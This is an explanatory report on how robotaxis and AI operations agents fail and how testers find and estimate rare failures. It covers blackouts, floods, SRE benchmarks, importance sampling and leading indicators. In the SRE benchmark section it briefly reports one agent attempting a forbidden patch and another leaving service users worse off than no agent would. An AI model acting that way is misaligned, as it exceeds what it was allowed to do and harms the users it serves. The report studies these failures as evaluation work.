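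The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. By then, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and in that case the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel just before impact.

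Under those braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its speed of nearly 45 miles per hour, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. It detected the pedestrian about three and a half seconds before that braking deadline, but recognised the danger almost a second after the deadline.

The NTSB nevertheless identified the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, who was supposed to catch such errors but was looking at a phone. It cited Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. A fault injection test could have exposed the defect by switching an object's label several times while leaving its position correct.

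The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a more mixed case. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit them again. Cruise commissioned an investigation by a law firm and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and included both in its filing (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the second collision either.

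The robotaxi made its error after the impact. It braked to a stop, but its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over. It should have made an emergency stop. Instead, it moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath.

The car detected the collision but misjudged what kind it was, as Wanjari's argument would predict. But according to Cruise, the car's software also had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, and did not classify or track her after the impact. Interpreting the impact better would therefore have required better detection of the person. The car was also already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error it did not recognise that lane as an acceptable place to stop.

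On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. It detected water that was potentially too deep to cross but "proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The car was in San Antonio, and nobody was hurt, The Next Web (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

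The filing leaves the description of the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, which would be an error of interpretation, or it may have assessed the risk correctly and applied a rule that only slowed the car. Either way, Waymo's interim remedy keeps the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely. This protects passengers but does not improve how the software interprets deep water. Flooded streets in San Francisco stranded Waymo cars again that November.

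### AI agents that repair online services

Researchers already score the stages separately for AI agents that do site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. They inject faults into a running shop or booking site made up of many small programs, then check whether the agent notices each fault, finds its source and repairs it.

AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research and several universities, is an influential early benchmark of this kind. Of its 86 scenarios, 32 test fault detection, 28 fault location, 13 root-cause analysis and 13 repair, according to *AOI* (2026). The survey *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) concludes from AIOpsLab that the main bottleneck is interpreting data rather than obtaining it, because agents with access to the same records differ widely in diagnostic accuracy. But some of that difference may come from which records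 each agent reads. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) addresses this by scoring both the evidence an agent gathers and its final answer, in 754 cases covering 57 types of fault.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise AIOpsLab for splitting each incident into isolated tasks, since in practice what an engineer learns while diagnosing a fault shapes the repair. They also object that AIOpsLab and another benchmark, ITBench, mostly inject one failure into an otherwise healthy system. SREGym's 90 problems include harmless background disturbances, several faults at once, and groups of failures with a shared cause. The agent submits a diagnosis and then attempts a repair in the same running system.

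The newest results vary greatly with the conditions.

| Benchmark | Noticing and grouping alerts | Location and cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, May 2026 | Not scored separately | 38.1% to 72.6% | 40.4% to 78.5% |
| SRE-Marathon, September 2026 | Best 77.5% | Best 49.1% | Best 2.4% |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Best 64.3% for the whole task |

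In SREGym, the highest repair score exceeds the highest diagnosis score by about six percentage points. At least one agent must therefore have repaired some problems it had not diagnosed correctly. Clark and colleagues also found that agents facing compound failures tended to explain one fault and miss the other.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) came closest to the conditions of a blackout. It injected about sixty faults over an hour, with around six active at a time and as many as eleven at the peak. Every two minutes, the agent received the accumulated alerts and had to work out which belonged together, without being told when any fault began.

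Their score follows the same order as the formula for a correct outcome. For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for then locating it, which means naming the responsible component and the exact defect, and the last third for then repairing it in time. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100. It linked 77.5% of the faults to alerts, and its total score implies that it located about 59% of those. It repaired about 1% of the faults it had located. Another agent, ORBIT, linked 76.8% of the faults to alerts but located none of them when it ran on the same language model.

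The repair figures partly reflect the limited time available. The test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and the best system typically took about three minutes to notice one. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service but chose the wrong actions, trying two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before it reached the right remedy too late. The two language models in the study, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are also well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

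The number of simultaneous faults also seemed to affect how well agents handled them. One agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the runs with about sixty. Tian and colleagues caution that the shorter runs differed in other ways. During the long run, the same agent's incident reports rose from about 4 to 36 per two-minute session as faults accumulated, but it took hardly any more action.

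*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used 20 tasks built on real open-source applications and checked that each repair was safe as well as effective. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else. An agent that passes nearly two thirds of such tasks is useful, but the tasks do not test it on dozens of simultaneous faults.

### Who decides what the right interpretation was

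Testers need a test oracle, a rule or judgement for deciding what the correct response would have been. An injected fault provides one for the cause, because the testers know what they broke. They can usually establish the extent too, by counting the dark signals. Severity and urgency are judgements, however, and a fire dispatcher may consider a blocked side street urgent when a fleet manager does not.

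A diagnosis can be hard to score even when the cause is known. AIOpsLab requires an agent's answer to match a fixed label, and Clark and colleagues found that such rules often mark correct answers as wrong. Tian and colleagues also require an exact match, which makes scoring repeatable but may penalise a sound diagnosis that is worded differently. Overlapping faults also make scoring harder, since between 39% and 76% of alerts in Tian and colleagues' three test applications were compatible with more than one active fault.

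SREGym uses a language model to judge each diagnosis. The model answers nine yes-or-no questions about the diagnosis, covering the fault's location, details and scope, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. The scope questions penalise an agent for blaming too much or too little of the system, which is the kind of error Wanjari attributes to Waymo's cars.

To check the judge, a human expert scored 100 diagnoses independently. The two agreed on 95% of them. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

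κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement of about 50%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two other language models agreed with each other more closely, at 0.94, than either did with the expert, at 0.70 and 0.76. Clark and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the questions matter more than the choice of judge. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The check also used only one expert, so it can't show how often experts would disagree with each other.

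For robotaxis, testers could ask a traffic engineer, a dispatcher and a fleet operator to judge each case separately before they see the car's answer. If the experts agree, testers can use their answer as the pass mark. If they disagree, averaging their ratings would wrongly give medium urgency to a case that half of them consider urgent and half consider harmless. It is better to accept any answer that one of the experts can defend, or to exclude such cases from the score and report how many there were. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, judge outputs as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for a similar reason, since some tasks have no single correct answer.

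The experts should also see only what the car could have known at the time. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, the utility's optimistic estimates gave observers good reason to expect a short outage. Someone who knows how the evening ended will judge the same evidence more harshly. Testers can allow for uncertainty by having the system report a probability, q, that the outage covers the district, with a penalty of (q − 1)² if it does and q² if it does not. On balanced pairs, a system with only local evidence can do no better than report 0.5 every time, for an average penalty of 0.25. A system with good information can start near 0.5 and move towards the correct answer as reports come in.

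Outcome measures avoid most of these disputes. Testers can count how many minutes an ambulance waited without agreeing on how severe a dark traffic signal is. Outcome measures are also the only option when testers cannot see inside the system, and they are fairer when several interpretations lead to equally good actions. However, they miss a wrong interpretation when the test is too easy for it to affect the outcome. For example, a car that mistakes every power cut for a blown fuse will still pass if an assistant answers within seconds.

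An agent can also score well on interpretation and still cause harm. In SRE-Marathon, an agent called RAG was second best at locating faults when it ran on Kimi K2.5, but users of the services it managed suffered about 50% more errors and delays than they would have with no agent. With the other language model, it located far fewer faults and left users slightly better off. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends giving agents more authority only when tests at that level of authority show that they restore the service with acceptable side effects. By that standard, an operator that wants its cars to cross dark signals without confirmation would first have to show that they do so safely during a simulated blackout, however well they score on recognising one.

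## Finding rare scenarios and estimating their risk

An operator cannot prepare its fleet equally well for every scenario that a simulation can produce. It has to find the scenarios that cause failures and estimate how often each will happen. Engineers can start on a repair after finding a single example of a failure, but to prioritize repairs, they need to know whether a scenario will occur every month or once in a thousand years. DriveFI's search, for instance, found hundreds of hazardous faults but did not estimate how often any of them would occur.

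### What driving without an incident can prove

Suppose that each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 crossings of dark traffic signals without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is therefore still about 1 in 100 crossings.

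Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard ISO 21448 contains the same calculation for test drives. To pass, the test vehicles must drive −ln(α)/A kilometres without the event, where A is the highest acceptable rate of the event per kilometre and α is the accepted risk of passing a system whose true rate is higher. With α at 5%, a system that may brake for no reason at most once per million kilometres must drive about three million kilometres without doing so.

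Test driving to show that disasters are rare enough would require impractical distances. Concas and colleagues cite an argument by Koopman about a million cars that each drive for an hour a day. If the public accepts one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the average time between failures has to be a billion driving hours. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, the whole fleet would need to drive for more than eight years without a catastrophic failure.

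Ordinary driving measures common events well. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 180 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Most crashes happen one at a time and in different places, so each mile is nearly an independent trial.

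### Why those miles say little about a blackout

Four days before the San Francisco blackout, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported Waymo's latest crash data. After the blackout, Waymo cited its more than 100 million miles of experience as a reason for confidence. That experience is strong evidence about crashes but weak evidence about regional power cuts. A power cut affects all the cars in a city at once, so a day's driving by 800 cars counts as only one trial when estimating that risk.

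Suppose the invented fleet of 800 cars drives 100,000 miles a day for two years and never meets a large power cut. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one power cut per 24 million miles. The fleet drives that far in about eight months, so the evidence is compatible with three large power cuts every two years. More cars would give no more information about how often the power fails. A fleet ten times as large would have an upper bound of one power cut per 240 million miles, but it would drive that distance in the same eight months.

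The calculation in ISO 21448 has the same weakness. Betschinske and colleagues note that its statistical model assumes events are independent and that two almost never happen at once. A blackout that stops hundreds of cars breaks both assumptions.

Miles driven without a blackout also provide no examples of how the fleet behaves in one, and even miles driven during a blackout provide little evidence of how a much larger fleet would behave.

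### Ten million simulations

Simulation can provide as many blackouts as the testers want, but random simulation is slow when failures are rare. If a scenario drawn at random fails with probability p, testers who want a relative standard error of ε need about

N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

runs. For p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10%, N is ten million. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from one batch to the next. At ten minutes per run, one computer would need 190 years.

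The rule of three requires fewer runs because it gives only an upper bound on the failure probability p. A team that sees no failures in 300,000 random runs can be 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁵, but it does not know how far below, and it has no failure to study.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The testers draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, instead of from the real-world distribution p, and estimate the failure probability by

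P(fail) ≈ (1/N) × sum over i from 1 to N of F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th scenario, and F is 1 if it ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the scenario's weight. If testers draw a scenario 500 times as often as it would naturally occur, each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose a large power cut happens on one evening in 1,000, 20% of these power cuts leave an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi, and ambulances never get stuck this way otherwise. The true probability of a stuck ambulance is then 0.0002 per evening. A thousand evenings drawn at random would contain about one power cut and most likely no stuck ambulance.

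The testers instead give half of the simulated evenings a power cut. In 1,000 runs they see about 500 power cuts and 100 stuck ambulances. Each stuck ambulance has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, with a relative standard error of about 9.5%. Random simulation would need about 555,000 runs to match that error.

This example is easy because the testers know which scenarios to favour. When they don't, they can use the cross-entropy method, one of several described in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). They draw a batch of scenarios, keep the most dangerous 1% to 20%, adjust q to produce more like them, and repeat until failures are common. By then, researchers had already used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars.

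Newer versions of importance sampling handle complicated problems better. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with a series of intermediate steps towards failure. In numerical examples, it accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ with fairly small samples, and its advantage over two older methods grew as failures became rarer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on the likely error of an estimate from a limited number of runs.

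### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare ones. For example, testers might want the probability that a robotaxi delays an ambulance by more than 40 minutes:

P(> 40) = P(> 2) × P(> 5 | > 2) × P(> 10 | > 5) × P(> 20 | > 10) × P(> 40 | > 20)

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵, but the testers only ever have to estimate probabilities of one in ten. The usual procedure chooses the levels as it goes:

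1. Draw 1,000 scenarios at random from the real-world distribution and simulate them.
2. Sort them by the length of the delay, and set the next level so that the worst 10% lie beyond it.
3. Multiply the running estimate by 0.1. Discard the other 90% and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change each copy slightly at random. Reject changes that bring the delay back below the level, and accept the others at rates that preserve the real-world probabilities.
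5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 40 minutes.

If the runs at each level were independent, 22,500 runs in total would give the same 10% error as ten million random runs. The real reduction is smaller because the copies resemble their originals and step 4 needs extra simulations.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, measured how much splitting saves over random simulation when testing openpilot, the driver-assistance program. Their simulated car shared about a kilometre of motorway with five others for up to ten seconds. The weather, starting positions and behaviour of the other cars varied between runs. A run counted as a failure if the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision. The team used about 160,000 random runs as the reference.

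For the most dangerous events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of up to ten for the same number of runs. Random simulation was better for events more common than about one in 1,000. The team then trained a generative model on the failures splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This combination needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling, including the runs used for splitting.

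Openpilot had an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 simulated runs, or one per 1,250 miles. The simulation left out two of openpilot's usual protections, a radar and a human driver who could intervene.

Some of the failures happened because one program misinterpreted another's output. When low sun blinded the camera, the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software didn't allow enough for that uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the other car. Norden and colleagues point out that testing either program alone would not have exposed the problem.

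*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked industry practitioners about published techniques, found that some already use subset simulation, a form of splitting. Their main complaint was that the methods work poorly when a scenario has very many variables. A blackout simulation with 800 cars and 1,000 signals has very many, so its testers would first have to reduce these to a few, such as the number of dark signals and the length of the outage.

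### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely ways a system can fail, but doesn't estimate their total probability. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships. It describes a well-known early application that searched for the most likely ways a mid-air collision could occur despite a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system.

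The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. At each step of a simulated drive, the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another car, and the simulator applies it. The score includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances lower it more. If the drive ends without a collision, the score also drops by an amount that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles. Over many drives, the program learns to cause collisions using the most likely disturbances it can.

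*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) applies the method to a commercial self-driving truck program. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a motorway, and the search could change only where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. The paper also tests diffusion sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and draws new runs from it. The table shows the results after both methods had trained on 1,000 runs.

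| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0 | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

The 94.6% measures how well the search learned, not how dangerous the truck is. The random runs are a better guide to the danger. By the rule of three, no collisions in 2,000 runs means a collision rate of at most 0.15% per cut-in. That limit applies only to the position errors the team assumed, which were the largest that a safety requirement might allow and were not measured from the truck's sensors. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that failure rates can mislead when researchers publish them without showing that they reflect real-world outcomes.

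Diffusion sampling found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and far more likely under the assumed errors. In five of the nine collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, which suggests a planning defect that engineers can fix.

### The two factors of blackout risk

All three methods need real-world probabilities to start from, and no driving simulator can supply the probability of a power cut. It is easier to keep that number separate:

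P(harm) = P(event) × P(harm | event)

Betschinske and colleagues describe the same division for a car that fails to detect an object. The failure rate equals the rate at which objects appear multiplied by the probability of missing one. Testers can estimate the two factors by different methods. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong, the product has at most a 10% chance of being wrong.

For a blackout, fault injection and fleet-level simulation can help estimate the second factor but not the first, because the testers switch off the signals themselves. The frequency of power cuts has to come from the utility's records, and the frequency of storms and earthquakes from weather and seismic records. The US Geological Survey, for example, estimated a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay region between 2014 and 2043, or about 4% a year.

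Records rarely contain exactly the data the operator needs. Utilities count customers without power rather than dark traffic signals, and the size of an outage changes over time. PG&E said the San Francisco outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Suppose a city has had two large power cuts in 20 years. Their estimated frequency is 0.1 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.012 to 0.36. The operator simulates such power cuts under different assumptions about staffing and congestion. Depending on the assumptions, between 10% and 60% of the simulated cuts delay an ambulance by more than ten minutes, with a best estimate of 30%.

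| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power cuts per year | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Probability that one delays an ambulance | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Power cuts with a delayed ambulance, per year | 0.0012 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average interval | 830 years | 33 years | 5 years |

The highest result is 180 times the lowest. The power records account for a factor of 30 and the simulations for a factor of six, so adding records from similar cities would narrow the range more than running more simulations.

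The operator can still compare designs without knowing the first factor. If a new rule for dark signals lowers the second factor from 0.3 to 0.1, it removes two thirds of the risk whether power cuts come every three years or every eighty. But the operator needs the first factor to decide if the rule is worth its cost or if they should work on floods first.

The operator should also add up the risk from power cuts of different sizes. Suppose the city also has a small power cut every year with a 0.2% chance of delaying an ambulance, and a huge one every century with a 95% chance. The small ones add 0.002 delays a year and the huge ones 0.0095, compared with 0.03 from the large ones. In this city, a team that tested only the huge power cuts would miss most of the risk.

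The second factor goes out of date as the fleet changes. Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to adjust a probability measured on an earlier version of a system. They assessed ten approaches to reducing road tests, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Events without a usable frequency

Some events, such as a defective software update that stops an operator's entire fleet, have no useful record. If such an event has not happened in two years, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.5 a year, which is too high to be useful. Laplace's formula estimates the probability of an event that has occurred s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit for the trials. If each year is a trial, the probability is 25% a year. If each month is a trial, it is 1 in 26 a month, or about 38%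 a year.

Expert judgement can use knowledge that such formulas ignore. Engineers who run the update process can estimate how often a serious defect gets past each check, and some checks may have records. But experts tend to be too sure of their estimates, and colleagues at one company may share a mistaken assumption. An organiser can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. The organiser should also refuse any estimate of exactly zero, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it.

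A regulator can avoid the argument over probabilities by setting a scenario that the operator must survive, as bank regulators do when they test whether banks could withstand a severe recession. Koopman wants a similar test for robotaxis. After the blackout, he said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not require proof that a fleet could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). He also called the robotaxis' failure "entirely foreseeable", and an event can be foreseeable even if nobody knows how often it happens.

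Such a test gives a clear result, but someone has to choose how severe it is. Suppose a regulator allows an average response time of two minutes. With 70 assistants and no information about the extent of the outage, the invented fleet passes with 100 dark signals and fails with 300. The regulator cannot judge which test is reasonable without some idea of how likely each outage is. A company may also prepare for the published scenario and neglect others, so the regulator should vary the details.

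Ranking events by consequence also requires no frequency estimates, and it draws attention to irreversible disasters. However, it can badly misdirect a budget. An event that delays 20 ambulances once in 200 years ranks above one that delays a single ambulance every month, although the second causes 120 times as many delays. The ranking is therefore most useful for choosing which scenarios to put in a stress test. Even a rough expert estimate of frequency is better than none for deciding how much to spend.

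### How a search can mislead

The simulator scores each scenario that a search program tries, so the search will favour scenarios where a flaw in the simulator raises the score. If simulated drivers never mount the kerb to let an ambulance through, a search for long delays will soon find dozens of narrow streets where the ambulance waits forever. Norden and colleagues stress that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator. Testers should try to reproduce a surprising failure in a different simulator or on a closed track before redesigning anything.

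The scoring rule can also distort the results. In the truck study, a collision required errors that shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. The search also shifted it to the right beforehand, which improved the score but didn't contribute to the collision. An engineer who assumed the whole pattern was needed to cause the collision might look for a sensor defect that doesn't exist.

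Many of the failures a search finds may be instances of the same one. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on a single pattern. They grouped 300 of the collisions it found by the shape of the position errors and identified three types. A team that reported these as 300 different failures would greatly exaggerate what it had learned, and a team that fixed the most common type might wrongly believe it had nearly finished.

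Settling on one failure pattern is worse when estimating a probability, because the missing failures make the system look safer than it is. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this on a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions, checked against 100 million random samples. One existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's method avoids the error by spreading its samples more widely. Repeating a biased search may not reveal the problem, since every run can miss the same region and give a similar estimate.

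Testers can reduce the risk of missing failures by running some of their tests on scenarios spread evenly over the whole range. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this as a fallback when nobody knows where the failures lie and the hardest cases have not exposed any.

Tests cover only the variables in the model, even when they are spread evenly. If the model leaves out battery charge, a million runs without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the probability of failure from the causes it includes, but they put no bound on failures from flat batteries.

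## Checking assumptions as a deployment grows

A simulation that doesn't model battery charge implicitly assumes that cars can always reach a charger in time. Once an assumption like this is written down, the operator can measure whether it still holds as the fleet grows.

### Turning an assumption into an alarm

An operator might assume that a remote assistant answers a car's request within 30 seconds, to use an illustrative target. The operator can't check this assumption as worded, because "answers" could mean picking up the request or resolving it, and one late reply in a million would make it false. The operator can instead test whether assistants pick up at least 99% of requests within 30 seconds.

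The operator also has to know the range in which this holds. Under the assumptions behind Erlang C, the share of requests that wait longer than t minutes is

P(wait > t) = P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

The invented operations centre has 35 assistants who each complete one request a minute. On an ordinary day, with 26.7 requests a minute, 0.13% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds. The share reaches 1% at about 29 requests a minute, so the assumption fails if demand rises by 9%. If each car sends a request every 30 minutes, the fleet reaches that demand when it grows from 800 cars to about 870. In the simulated power cut with 100 dark signals, the assumption fails with about 350 cars on the move.

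Counting requests in five-minute windows is a better way to detect a surge than the obvious indicator, the monthly share of requests picked up on time, and the count rises before waiting times do. The centre handles about 1.15 million requests a month. If all 6,300 requests in a three-hour surge were late, the monthly share of late requests would still be only about 0.7%, and the centre would meet its target.

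An ordinary five-minute window has about 133 requests. A threshold of 145, or 29 a minute, would cause a false alarm in about one window in six, while a threshold of 180 would cause one about every seven weeks. In the simulated power cut, the count would pass 180 within about four minutes, but by then up to 90 cars could be waiting for an assistant.

A threshold of 180 would not catch slow growth in ordinary demand. To detect that, the operator can track the weekly average, which varies so little by chance that a rise to 28 requests a minute would be unmistakable.

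An assumption register holds entries like this one. The numbers below are all invented.

| Assumption | Holds while | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants pick up 99% of requests within 30 seconds | 35 are on duty and requests stay below 29 a minute | Requests in five minutes | 180 | Stop new trips in the area and call in staff |
| Dark signals are isolated | Outages affect only a few junctions | Different dark signals seen in ten minutes | 5 | Check the utility's outage map |
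| A stopped car leaves room to pass | Stopped cars are far apart | Junctions with two or more waiting cars | 3 | Release the front cars first and reroute the others |
| Cars reach a charger in time | Traffic is moving | Cars in a jam with under two hours of charge | 10 | Send them to the nearest parking |

Each action needs a person on shift who can order it without asking for permission, because otherwise the response to an alarm has to wait in a queue for approval.

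### Leveson's leading indicators

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out a method for this in *A systems approach to risk management through leading indicators* (2015). She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption behind a system's safety has failed or is weakening. Analysts first collect the assumptions from a hazard analysis that covers managers, staff and procedures as well as machinery. They then decide how and when to check each one, and what to do if it fails.

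Leveson distinguishes shaping actions, which keep an assumption true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the 30-second target, hiring assistants is a shaping action and arranging emergency parking is a hedging action. She also uses signposts, which are foreseeable changes that should prompt a review, such as the fleet reaching 870 cars.

Her method only requires judging whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how probable that failure is. This suits events with no usable frequency data, but it can produce a long list of assumptions with little guidance on which to check first.

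### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, first published in 2020, for the safety cases of autonomous products. Philip Koopman was the principal author of its first draft. Each safety performance indicator in UL 4600 links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the claim is that assistants pick up 99% of requests within 30 seconds, but they pick up only 97% in that time, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. The company then has to fix the operation or revise its argument that the operation is safe.

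UL 4600 leaves the choice of thresholds largely to the company, and its indicators cover only the claims in the safety case. If the safety case includes no claim about remote assistants during a power cut, there will be no indicator for them. A company could therefore use Leveson's search to find the assumptions and UL 4600's indicators to monitor them.

There is little evidence that either method prevents accidents. No published comparison seems to show that organisations using them have fewer accidents, and serious accidents are too rare to compare easily. The San Francisco blackout offers some indirect support. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, so an alarm within five minutes, with an agreed action, could have gained about 50 minutes, although it is easier to choose the right indicator in hindsight.

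There is better evidence that a badly chosen indicator does harm. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A robotaxi company that judges its readiness for a blackout by crashes per mile would make a similar mistake.

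### Waymo's alert and its blackout label

By January 2026 Waymo had both of its main changes in place: the internal alert for sudden rises in dark-signal requests, and the label that marks a region as blacked out so that Waymo's cars send fewer of these requests.

The alert is a leading indicator of the kind Leveson describes, but it covers only dark traffic signals. Waymo has not published what threshold triggers the alert or what action follows.

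The regional label is more powerful and riskier, because one wrong label can mislead every car in the region at once. Suppose a car in the invented fleet fails to detect a red light at one junction in 10,000, perhaps because of low sun. An assistant who checked the camera image might spot the red lamp. If a wrong label makes the car skip that check, it will treat the junction as a four-way stop while the cross traffic has a green light. With 800 cars each reaching a signal every minute, this would happen about five times an hour.

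A missing label, or one that someone removes too early, would bring back the surge of requests. Utility data alone may not prevent this, since PG&E estimated in December 2025 that power would return sooner than it did.

Waymo said police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported that the company recalled its robotaxis on 20 November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions. The blackout label makes cars less likely to ask for help in the districts where they are most likely to meet an officer directing traffic, though nothing suggests that it caused the problems behind the recall.

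The label can also keep the alert from triggering. Once cars stop sending requests about dark signals, the request count stays low even if they are crossing badly. The operator therefore needs a second indicator for marked regions, such as hard braking at junctions with dark signals.

Several safeguards would limit the damage from a wrong label. The operator could require the utility's map to match the cars' observations, try each label on a few cars first, and make it expire after 20 minutes unless someone renews it. A car that sees cross traffic passing through without stopping could also still send a request despite the label. But every added check delays the label, and in the simulated power cut a long queue forms within a few minutes.

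### What later outages show

The journalist Joe Eskenazi told KQED that San Francisco had several more power cuts after 20 December. Neither Waymo nor the city appears to have published how the fleet performed in them. Good performance in small outages would prove little, because Waymo says the old confirmation rule also worked in them. Only a power cut large enough to have overwhelmed the assistants under the old rule would test whether the new system is better.

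Waymo could run such a test without waiting for another fire by replaying its records of 20 December in simulation, first with the label switched on, then with the label late, missing or in the wrong place.

### Withdrawing the fleet

An operator can also take its cars off the road, a fallback for the whole fleet rather than for one car. Waymo has done this repeatedly for floods. It paused service in San Francisco on 25 December 2025 after a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). In May 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta and Texas after flooding stranded a car and with more storms on the way (AP, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*). The pause eventually covered six cities, including Nashville (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*).

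On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a register entry compiled from press reports. Waymo paused service at about 11 am, and the cars were still off duty at 3 pm. One car blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. The suspension covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and Waymo said it would resume service when road conditions improved, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

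Waymo acted sooner the following week. ABC News reported that the company paused its Bay Area service from 4 am on Monday 23 November, citing forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

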